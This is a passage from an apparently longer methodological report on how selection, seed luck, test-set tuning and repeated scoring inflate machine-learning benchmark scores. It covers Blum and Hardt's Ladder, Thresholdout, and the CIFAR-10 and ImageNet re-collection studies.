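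The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this is inflated by 0.9 points. If the 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the inflation would have been nearly 5 points. Even 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was above 1 point on seven of them.

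To check the method, they ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half, to imitate a new year's test set. The winner's first score was off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

### Lucky random seeds

A single team can produce many entries by training the same system with different random seeds. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained one neural network 100,000 times on each of seven language tasks, changing only the seed. They assigned half of the copies to "approach A" and the other half to a second, identical approach. A significance test with a threshold of 0.05 should show a significant difference between identical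 approaches about 5% of the time.

One of the tasks was CoNLL 2003, a shared task on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. On its English data, the test found a significant difference in 31% of the pairs. Across the seven tasks, the share ranged from 11% to 34%.

Researchers usually train several copies of a model and enter the one that scores best on the development set. Reimers and Gurevych imitated this by taking the best of every 50 copies, but 22% of the pairs of selected copies still had significantly different test scores on English CoNLL 2003. Development scores predicted test scores poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.23.

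The significance test worked as intended. It checks whether two particular trained copies differ, and these often did, but one better copy doesn't show that the approach behind it is better. Reimers and Gurevych therefore advise organisers of shared tasks to collect at least six copies of each system, trained with different seeds, and to compare the full sets of scores. When they compared 25 copies with 25 others, the share of false differences was close to 5% on every task.

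### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies that build language models can also score several versions in private and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes. Using records of two million of these contests, they identified 27 unreleased models that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March.

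Singh and colleagues' estimate of how much a company gains by picking the best of many variants is weak. They simulated variants with an average score of 1,200, and they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is sound, since the gain is proportional to that spread. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the site and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models there.

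Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The 95% margins were about 21 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap, as LMArena pointed out. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of chance. If 27 equally good variants had margins that wide, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

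A company that picks the best of several variants may get a model that is actually better, since variants are rarely identical. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so part of it is probably real. LMArena defends private testing on these grounds and says any developer may do it.

Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so luck in private testing affects the score less over time. Once there are as many new votes as old ones, about half the inflation is left. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. An annual test set has a fixed number of questions, so an inflated score stays in the table and the correction comes only with the next year's set.

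### Tuning on the test set

Builders also make many versions of a system when they tune its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Textbooks recommend comparing the versions on a development set and using the test set only once. But some widely used software, including the official PyTorch example for training image classifiers, keeps the version that scores best on the same images researchers use to report results.

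Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates scores. They used five benchmarks and eight model architectures on each, and repeated the following steps 30 times for every architecture:

1. Divide the available examples at random into a training set, a development set and a test set, the last two of equal size.
2. Choose 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
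3. Score all 30 models on both the development set and the test set.
4. Pick the model with the best development score and the model with the best test score, and compare the two models' test scores.

This made 36,000 trained models. Both choices came from the same 30 models and the same data, so the gap in the last step is due only to the set used for choosing. The gap can't be negative, because the model chosen on the test set has the highest test score in the group.

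| Benchmark | Task | Test examples per run | Gap (points) | Models that moved up when only they were tuned on the test set | Models that moved up when all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Recognising simplified digits | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Recognising small photographs | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
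| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The gap was smallest on the largest test set and largest on the smallest, as expected if it came from luck in the choice of questions. The gap was zero in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because the same model came first on both sets. The average gap was smaller than the standard deviation of the score from run to run for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark.

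Fregonara and colleagues also found that 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival when they tuned that model on the test set and its seven rivals on the development set. Only two of the 40 did when they tuned all eight on the test set. In both of those cases, the scores of the two models that swapped places had differed by much less than the normal variation between runs. The best model was the same on every benchmark.

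Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, so most but not all of the inflation cancelled out in comparisons between models. On RTE, the weakest model gained 2.8 points and the strongest 1.3, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.6 points to 13.0.

They also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues collected. The models chosen on the old test set averaged 86.12% accuracy and those chosen on the development set averaged 86.16%, so the former's advantage of about 0.1 points had disappeared.

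Fregonara and colleagues chose hyperparameters at random, 30 combinations at a time. A search that used earlier scores to choose the next combinations could overfit more. When they repeated the experiment for one model with 100 combinations and larger data sets, the gap was still small compared with the variation between runs. The CIFAR-10 models were so far apart that their order would have been hard to change in any case.

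The rankings also use averages over 30 runs, whereas a team usually has only one. In single runs, tuning every model on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. But two runs with proper tuning and different random splits ordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently. A ranking from one run is therefore unreliable even if nobody tunes on the test set.

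### When the search picks a worse system

Selection can also leave a team with a worse system than one it had already tried. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for such cases in the published records of seven large tuning studies. During a search, the current choice is the version with the best development score so far. They call it overtuning when an earlier choice had a lower true error than the current one. They estimated true error on separate test data.

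These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches that barely improved on the starting point. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement the search had found. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, and the final choice was worse than the first version tried. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of searches ended with a severe case.

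Schneider and colleagues found that overtuning was rarer and milder with more data. It was also less common when builders used repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data, than when they used a single development set. Longer searches made it more likely, but the increase levelled off.

Overtuning reduces the gain that carries over to later years, while the selection effect only inflates the score. A team that keeps searching on a small development set may publish a higher development score but enter a worse system than if it had stopped earlier.

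### One tuned entry among untuned ones

*An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a single entrant tuning on a public test set. It uses 22 leaderboards from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of drug-discovery data. Each leaderboard covers one ADMET property, such as how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes a drug, or whether the drug is toxic. Anyone can download the test answers.

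In one study, researchers built their own prediction model and tuned it in two ways. For the valid version, they chose the input features and hyperparameters using only the training data. For the other, they used the test data. The valid version reached the top three on two of 22 leaderboards. The version tuned on test data reached the top three on ten and came first on five.

Tuning on the test set moved the model from 16th place to second on a leaderboard for drug-induced liver injury, and from 14th to first on one for how quickly liver enzymes clear a drug. The model stayed in 21st place on a leaderboard for how much of a dose reaches the bloodstream. The ranks without test-set tuning also reflect a little selection, because Koleiev and colleagues counted the best rank among three stages of each version.

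Choosing features on the test data goes further than the random search in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, but model builders can do something similar by accident. Koleiev and colleagues found that a faulty function call had put test molecules into the data another researcher used to tune two leading models. After they corrected it, one model fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

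The same leaderboards also contain evidence of real quality. MapLight, which uses one fixed set of input features for all 22 properties, ranked in the top three on 17 of them. Luck or tuning on one test set can't easily explain such consistent results, and Koleiev and colleagues closely reproduced most of its scores.

### When selection changes the order

Selection changes a ranking mainly when teams do different amounts of it. The gain from selection grows slowly with the number of versions scored, so two teams that both select heavily gain similar amounts. In the example with 1,000 questions, a team that reports the best of 20 equally good versions gains only 0.4 points on a team that reports the best of ten, but 2.4 points on a team that scored a single version. A gain of 2.4 points can change the order if scores are close, as they are at the top of many of the drug leaderboards.

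When all systems go through the same amount of selection, their order is preserved only if they really differ. Luck still decides which of several nearly equal systems comes first. Xu and colleagues estimated that, with a new draw of tasks, the two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified would each come first about 30% of the time, and the third-place model 26% of the time. They could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

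When every team has tuned on the test set to a similar extent, the ranking is mostly sound but all the scores are too high. This puts a newcomer who tunes properly at a disadvantage. On RTE, a new method exactly as good as a published one could appear 1.3 to 2.8 points worse because the published score came from tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that such newcomers also tune on the test set and say so, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves both scores inflated.

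## Repeated scoring on the same test set

To tune their models, Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 combinations of settings at random before looking at any score. Developers usually score a system, change it in response to the result, and score it again on the same questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how a team's public score in a competition can keep rising while its model's true performance does not. (A "holdout" is data that a team keeps apart from training.) This is adaptive overfitting, and in the worst case it inflates scores far more than picking the best of many finished entries does.

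### Systems fixed in advance

Take k systems, all finished before anyone scores them on n questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one system's score is more than ε away from its true accuracy to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k systems is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

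ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 1.4 points of its true value when one system is scored, 2.3 points when a thousand are and 3.0 points when a million are. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of systems only through a logarithm.

The formula gives a larger figure for small test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The formula gives 25 points for those numbers, even if every entrant had finished its system before seeing any score.

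### When each score guides the next system

The formula no longer applies once a team uses its scores to decide what to build next, because different test questions would have led it to build different systems.

One way to repair the argument is to count every system the team might have built. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, so k scores can come out in up to (n + 1)^k ways, and each could lead to a different next system. Putting (n + 1)^k in place of k gives

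ε = √( [k·ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ)] / (2n) )

Now k is outside the logarithm. With 10,000 questions the margin is 7 points after ten scores, 22 after a hundred and 68 after a thousand, which makes the score almost useless as an estimate of true accuracy. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) uses a counting argument of this kind and gives an error of order √(ln k / n) for systems fixed in advance and √(k/n) for adaptive ones. The adaptive figure is not just a weakness of the proof, since known attacks reach it on yes/no questions.

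The same thing happens on a smaller scale in ordinary work. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to its system in sequence on a 2,000-question set and keeps each change that raises the score. None of the changes improves the system on average. Each one alters the outcome on 40 questions, and each of those questions is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. By luck, about nine of the 20 changes will raise the score, by about 0.3 points each. The team's score ends up about 2.5 points higher, though its system is no better than before. If the team had tried each change separately on the original system and kept only the best one, luck would have added about 0.6 points.

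### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that greatly raises a leaderboard score without using any knowledge of the task. It works on a test of n yes/no questions whose answers the organisers keep secret.

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Keep the sheets that scored above 50% and throw the rest away.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

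Voting helps because random sheets make their mistakes in different places. In this invented example, three sheets each get three of five questions right:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet A | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| Sheet B | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| Sheet C | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | 60% |
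| Majority | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |

With 100 questions, a random sheet typically scores 5 points away from 50%. Suppose the attacker submits 50 sheets. About 23 will score above 50%, averaging 54%, so each of them is slightly more likely than not to be right on any one of these questions. The majority vote of those 23 sheets will be right on about 66% of the questions. If the attacker submits 500 sheets, the vote will be right on about 91%.

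On any other 100 questions, the same vote will be right about 50% of the time. The attacker chose sheets by how well they matched the hidden answers to these questions, and that match carries no information about the answers to other questions.

An attacker who submits k random answer sheets on a test of n questions, then combines their results in one final sheet, gains about 0.23 × √(k/n) over chance, as long as the gain is small. On 4,000 questions, 1,000 random sheets would lift the final score by about 11 points, while the luckiest of the random sheets would score only about 2.6 points above chance. The random sheets obey the bound for systems fixed in advance, because the attacker wrote them without seeing any scores. A single submission that uses those scores is enough to break the bound.

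Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 hidden answers. They split the answers as Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, does in its contests: 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard, and the organisers would use the other 8,000 for the final ranking. The attacker doesn't need to know which answers count towards the leaderboard. The public score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while the final submission scored at chance on the other 8,000.

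Kaggle's main protections at the time were limiting how often teams could submit and rounding the scores. Rounding to five decimal places does not stop the attack, which in theory still works when reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points for 4,000 questions. Submission limits help more, since two submissions a day for 100 days would give the attacker about 5 points instead of 11.

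### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence starts from the observation that a leaderboard needs to show only the best result so far, so it doesn't have to give an accurate score for every submission. The organiser chooses a step size, for example 1 point, and does the following for each submission:

1. Compute its score on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than the step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest whole step.
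3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Suppose a team's submissions really score 80.0, 80.7, 79.0, 81.4, 81.9 and 82.3. With a step of 1 point, the team sees 80, 80, 80, 81, 81 and 82. It can't tell whether its second and third attempts were slightly better or worse than the first.

This gives the boosting attack little information. Among 1,000 random sheets, only seven or eight would set a new record even if no minimum improvement were required, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the others. In their simulation, Blum and Hardt strengthened the attack by combining only the record-setting sheets, but the Ladder's error still stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random sheets.

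The proof uses the counting argument again. With a step of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times between 0% and 100%, so a list of when it rose and to what value describes everything a team has seen. The number of possible histories then grows roughly like k^100, far more slowly than (n + 1)^k, so the error bound again depends on k only through a logarithm. With a well-chosen step, the error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the team uses its feedback.

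The guarantee is loose. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the theorem allows an error of up to 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. Lowering that limit to 3.5 points takes about a million questions. The Ladder does much better against the attacks Blum and Hardt tried, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds random noise to the method and improves the error bound to order 1/n^0.4 for n questions. Halving the error bound then takes between five and six times as many questions, compared with eight times for the original Ladder and four times for ordinary sampling error.

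Organisers also have to choose the step, and a step that suits the start of a contest may be too large near the end, when the leaders are close. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version with no step to choose, which publishes a new score when its gain over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. This amounts to a significance threshold of about 0.15. They call the test heuristic because the usual theory does not cover systems that depend on earlier scores.

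A margin that low prevents only part of the inflation. In the example of the 20 useless changes, keeping only gains above one standard error (0.3 points) would cut the false improvement from 2.5 points to 1.4. A margin of two standard errors would cut it to 0.3 points, but a change truly worth 0.3 points would be accepted less than one time in six. With the Ladder, a larger step prevents more overfitting but hides more small, real gains.

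To see how much the Ladder changes the rankings in an honest contest, Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten that were well within chance. Teams had overfitted little in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not how much it would help where teams overfit more.

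The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed to keep the error at a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that it isn't necessary to know who controls each account.

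### Leaderboards that report many scores

Many language model benchmarks now publish a score for each of several tasks, and users weight the tasks as they like. A system that sets no overall record may still set one on some mixture of tasks, so many more submissions earn feedback. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi prove that this can undo the Ladder's advantage. With a fixed number of tasks, the required test set size grows with ln k, as it does for systems fixed in advance. Once the number of tasks reaches a modest multiple of ln k, it grows with √k in the worst case, even if the organisers reveal only which system is approximately the best.

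Researchers tested the danger of repeated scoring on four published benchmarks with a version of the boosting attack. They took two language models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one model or the other at random. They used the feedback to build a final router that follows the majority of the successful ones. They then checked whether it ranked first on the reused questions and on others they had set aside. They ran 250 trials on each benchmark, with 2,048 submissions per trial on one and 32,768 on each of the other three.

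In one version of the experiment, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task unless an earlier system had done at least as well on all the tasks and better on one. The final router was a false winner, ranking first on the reused questions but not on the new ones, in 49% of trials on average in the first version and in 95% in the second. It did not rank first on the new questions in any trial.

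Requiring systems to win by a margin reduced false winners, but less when the attacker could see task scores. On HELM Capabilities, one of the benchmarks, requiring a gain of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8% when the attacker saw overall scores and from 93% to 67% when it saw task scores. Allouah and Duchi also propose a Frontier Ladder, which releases a system's results, with noise added, only if they beat all earlier results by a margin under some weighting of the tasks. This restores a guarantee when there are few tasks. They leave open whether developers who aren't attacking the benchmark ever come near this kind of failure.

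### The reusable holdout

The other well-known defence answers every query, but hides most of what the test set contains. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, had shown that adding noise makes it possible to answer very many adaptive questions accurately from one data set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned the idea into a practical algorithm, Thresholdout. The organiser keeps the holdout set secret, picks a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and handles each submitted system as follows:

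1. Compute the system's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than T plus a small random amount, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

When the scores agree, as they usually do, the team learns only that they agree, because it could have computed the training score itself. When they disagree, the noise hides the effect of any single holdout example. The proof relies on differential privacy, a property of randomised procedures whose output would hardly change if one record in the data were different. A team can't fit its system closely to individual examples if the answers barely depend on them.

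Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as its attributes and a coin toss as its label. An analyst then chose attributes in a common way, keeping those that were noticeably correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. The 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set then voted on each label. No classifier can be expected to do better than 50% on new data of this kind, but this one scored more than 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had checked attributes one at a time on the holdout set and then scored their vote on the same set, which is close to what the boosting attack does on purpose.

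When the analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real relationship to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise Thresholdout adds.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth as long as the team has overfitted the training set fewer than B times. As the number of holdout examples grows, the number of queries allowed can grow exponentially and B can grow almost quadratically, but the constants are large. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and B = 10, the theorem requires about 70 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for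 direct use.

The comparison with the training score is another limit. A large neural network can answer nearly all its training examples correctly, so its training score will usually be far above its holdout score. Every query then uses up some of the budget, and the organiser soon has to stop answering. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate of the score can replace the training score. In an annual evaluation, organisers might use the result on last year's set, but if this year's questions are harder for everyone, the two scores will differ too much each time and the budget will run out just as fast.

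Noise can't be left out in general. With noise, an organiser who holds n examples can answer about n² adaptive queries, and no efficient method can answer many more, as Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* They prove that any method without randomness can fail after roughly n queries, up to logarithmic factors, if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Against analysts with realistic computing power, a method can generate its own noise from the data and do as well as one that uses randomness, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The original Ladder works without noise because it reports only the best score so far, which is easier than answering every query.

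### More possible answers, slower attacks

Overfitting from repeated scoring is worst for yes/no questions. Feldman and colleagues studied questions with m possible answers, as in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. A random answer sheet gets only about one question in m right. After the attacker keeps the sheets with better than average scores, the correct answer to each question has a few more votes than it would get by chance. Relative to the random scatter in the votes, that surplus is about as large as it is for a yes/no question. But with 1,000 options the correct answer has to beat 999 others instead of one, and some of them will have many votes by luck.

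They proved that, as long as k is small compared with n/m, no attacker who starts without knowledge of the answers can gain more than about √(k/(nm)), leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of submissions needed for a given gain therefore grows at least in proportion to m. Their own efficient attack provably gains about √k/(m√n), and at that rate the number needed would grow with m². The true growth rate may lie between m and m². In their simulations, the number needed grew roughly as m to the power 1.2 or 1.3.

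Real developers start with some knowledge, so Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet with a standard model that was right on 75.1% of the test images. They used only the model's confidence in each category for each image, and made 5,200 queries in each attack.

| What the attacker did | Rise in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Used the model's confidence as a starting guess for every image | 0.42 |
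| Attacked only the 10,000 images where the model was least confident | 1.44 |
| Also chose only between the model's two likeliest categories | 3.0 |

The attack gained most when it turned the problem back into a choice between two answers on a smaller set of hard images. The gain for a capable system therefore depends on how many answers remain plausible on the questions it finds hard, which may be far fewer than the number of categories. Even so, 5,200 deliberate queries gained only 3 points, and a developer would be unlikely to do this by accident.

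### Attackers and ordinary developers

The worst case assumes that someone uses every score as efficiently as possible to fit the test set. Developers trying to improve a system mostly don't do this, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that if researchers react only when a new system is clearly better than the previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder algorithm to their own work.

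Similarity between systems may also protect a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that modern image classifiers make largely the same predictions, and that this allows a test set to be reused more times before overfitting, both in theory and in experiments. A thousand systems that agree on most images cover far fewer possibilities than a thousand random sets of answers. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) models mathematically how an analyst's knowledge changes as results come in. Depending on how the analyst responds, its error bounds range from those for systems fixed in advance to those for fully adaptive analysis. People could still overfit a small test set that many of them tune against, but these results explain why √(k/n) is a poor forecast of what usually happens.

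### Between one campaign and the next

An annual evaluation can avoid repeated scoring by using each test set only once. Entrants submit their results before anyone has seen a score on the new questions, so the list of systems is fixed in advance and the logarithmic bound applies. With 100 entries and 2,000 questions, all the scores are within 4.6 points of their true values with 95% probability. The next year's entrants can use everything learned from earlier tests, because none of it came from the new questions.

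This protection requires new questions every year. Five yearly sets of 2,000 questions take as much work to produce as one set of 10,000, which would have a margin of 2.0 points in the first year. But if the organisers kept scoring new entries on the same 10,000 questions, the bound would stop applying from the second year on, because teams would arrive with systems shaped by the first year's results.

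Once WMT has released a year's test set, anyone can score a system on it as many times as they like, and no organiser can limit the submissions, round the scores or add noise. The Ladder and Thresholdout don't work on a released set because both need someone to hold back the answers.

How much a team inflates its score on last year's test set depends on how it uses the set. The Amsterdam group that compared 14 candidate judges on the 2025 translations chose from a fixed list, so luck could add only a little. A group that rewrites its prompts after each score and keeps whatever raises it is doing what the team with 20 useless changes did. It may enter the next campaign expecting a lead of 2.5 points over its old system and find none. Any real improvements among the changes would carry over, but the group can't tell from the old score how much of the lead they account for.

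*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a 2026 competition to build models of living cells. Teams could make two submissions a day to a validation leaderboard, and the organisers kept the final results hidden until 20 November. The paper's team fell from the top 8.4% of the validation leaderboard to the top 12.6% of the 807 teams in the final. It attributes most of this fall to many weaker teams dropping out before the final, rather than to overfitting. The teams that dropped out had made a median of 6 submissions, against 17 for those that entered the final. With fewer weak teams left, the same quality of work earned a lower place.

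## Results when old systems met newly collected test sets

Researchers have scored old systems on new questions that the developers could not have tuned on, to check whether years of repeated scoring had made the most popular test sets nearly useless. Scores often fell sharply, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and most of the gains between them carried over.

### Rebuilding two image tests

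CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 set aside as the test set. Developers had competed on that test set for almost ten years when, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a second one by repeating the original procedure.

CIFAR-10's creators started with Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords, and paid students to pick out the clear ones. To build a new test set, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword. The mix of keywords within a class can be odd (the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber"), so they matched the proportions of the 25 most common keywords in each class. One of them took the students' role and selected about 9,000 candidates, and another took the original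 researcher's role and threw out the doubtful ones. They removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images, kept about 2,000 pictures, and ran no classifier on any until the set was complete.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from Flickr, the photo-sharing site they took to be the original source, using only pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They showed grids of 48 images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who marked the ones that showed a given object. The share of workers who mark an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained images from the old test set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate its mix of selection frequencies in each class. They then chose ten new images per class with the same mix, 10,000 in all.

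Every system did worse on the new images. These are some of the results:

| Test | System | Old set (%) | New set (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
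| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set, though the two best ImageNet systems in their table lost slightly less than 11. They estimated that the ImageNet loss equaled about five years of progress.

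The order barely moved. PNASNet's lead of 0.4 points over NASNet-A vanished, but each score on 10,000 images has a margin of about 0.9 points, so chance can explain that. PNASNet's lead over ResNet-152 grew from 4.6 points to 5.2. A straight line described the relation between old and new scores well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

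A CIFAR-10 system with 93% accuracy on the old images should get about 84.5% on the new ones, and a system with 97% should get about 91.2%. A gain of 4 points on the old set therefore corresponds to a gain of nearly 7 points on the new one.

Even some very small gains proved real. Cutout, a training trick that hides a random patch of each picture, added only 0.12 points to one Shake-Shake network on the old images, far too little to be statistically significant. On the new images it added about 1.5 points. That gain amounts to only about 30 pictures, but Cutout also helped a different network, by about 1 point on the old images and 2.2 on the new.

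### Harder images or overfitted systems

Random sampling of the new images can't explain drops this large. Even at 99.99% confidence, a score on 10,000 images should be within 2 points of the true value. Either the old scores were too high because developers had tuned on the old images, or the new images were harder.

The main evidence against tuning as the cause of the drops is that the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy was above 1 on both tests, so the later, more accurate systems dropped less than the early ones despite more rounds of tuning. CIFAR-10 models take little compute to train, so developers had probably tuned on that set more heavily than on ImageNet, yet its slope was higher. Retuning the hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 points of the CIFAR-10 drop.

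Recht and colleagues also showed how much the choice of images matters by building three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of Flickr candidates and checking the labels in each by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from images with a frequency of 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 |
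| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The first and last rows differ by about 14 points, as much as the range of accuracy among all the tested convolutional networks that were more accurate than AlexNet. Since a detail of the selection procedure had an effect this large, it is plausible that some unnoticed detail produced the whole drop.

The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test set can stretch gains by itself. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty τ, every system has a skill s, and the system is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the system's accuracy is

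Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies, which is called the probit scale, turns the relation between two test sets into an exact straight line:

probit(new) = u × probit(old) + v, with u = √( (σ₁² + 1) / (σ₂² + 1) ) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

If the new images are harder but equally varied, u is 1, and every system moves down the probit scale by the same amount. A shift of 0.5 takes one system from 97% to 91.6% and another from 93% to 83.5%. The gain doubles from 4 points to about 8, although the better system is no more robust than before, because the same gap on the probit scale is fewer percentage points when accuracy is close to 100%.

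On the probit scale, the line from the weakest to the strongest system in the table has a slope of 1.00 for CIFAR-10, and the line from AlexNet to PNASNet has a slope of 0.94 for ImageNet. The strong systems kept nearly all of their advantage, which leaves room for only a little overfitting. Recht and colleagues say that the model is an illustration and not the true explanation, though accuracies fit a line better on the probit scale than as raw percentages.

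They also say that their results can't exclude overfitting that inflates every system's score by about the same amount. To detect it, researchers would need new images from exactly the same source as the old ones, such as a portion that the creators had held back from the start. Such inflation would matter to anyone who wants to know how often a classifier is right, but it would not affect a gain, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It mostly cancelled in this way when Fregonara and colleagues tuned all their models on the test set.

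### A bias in the choice of new images

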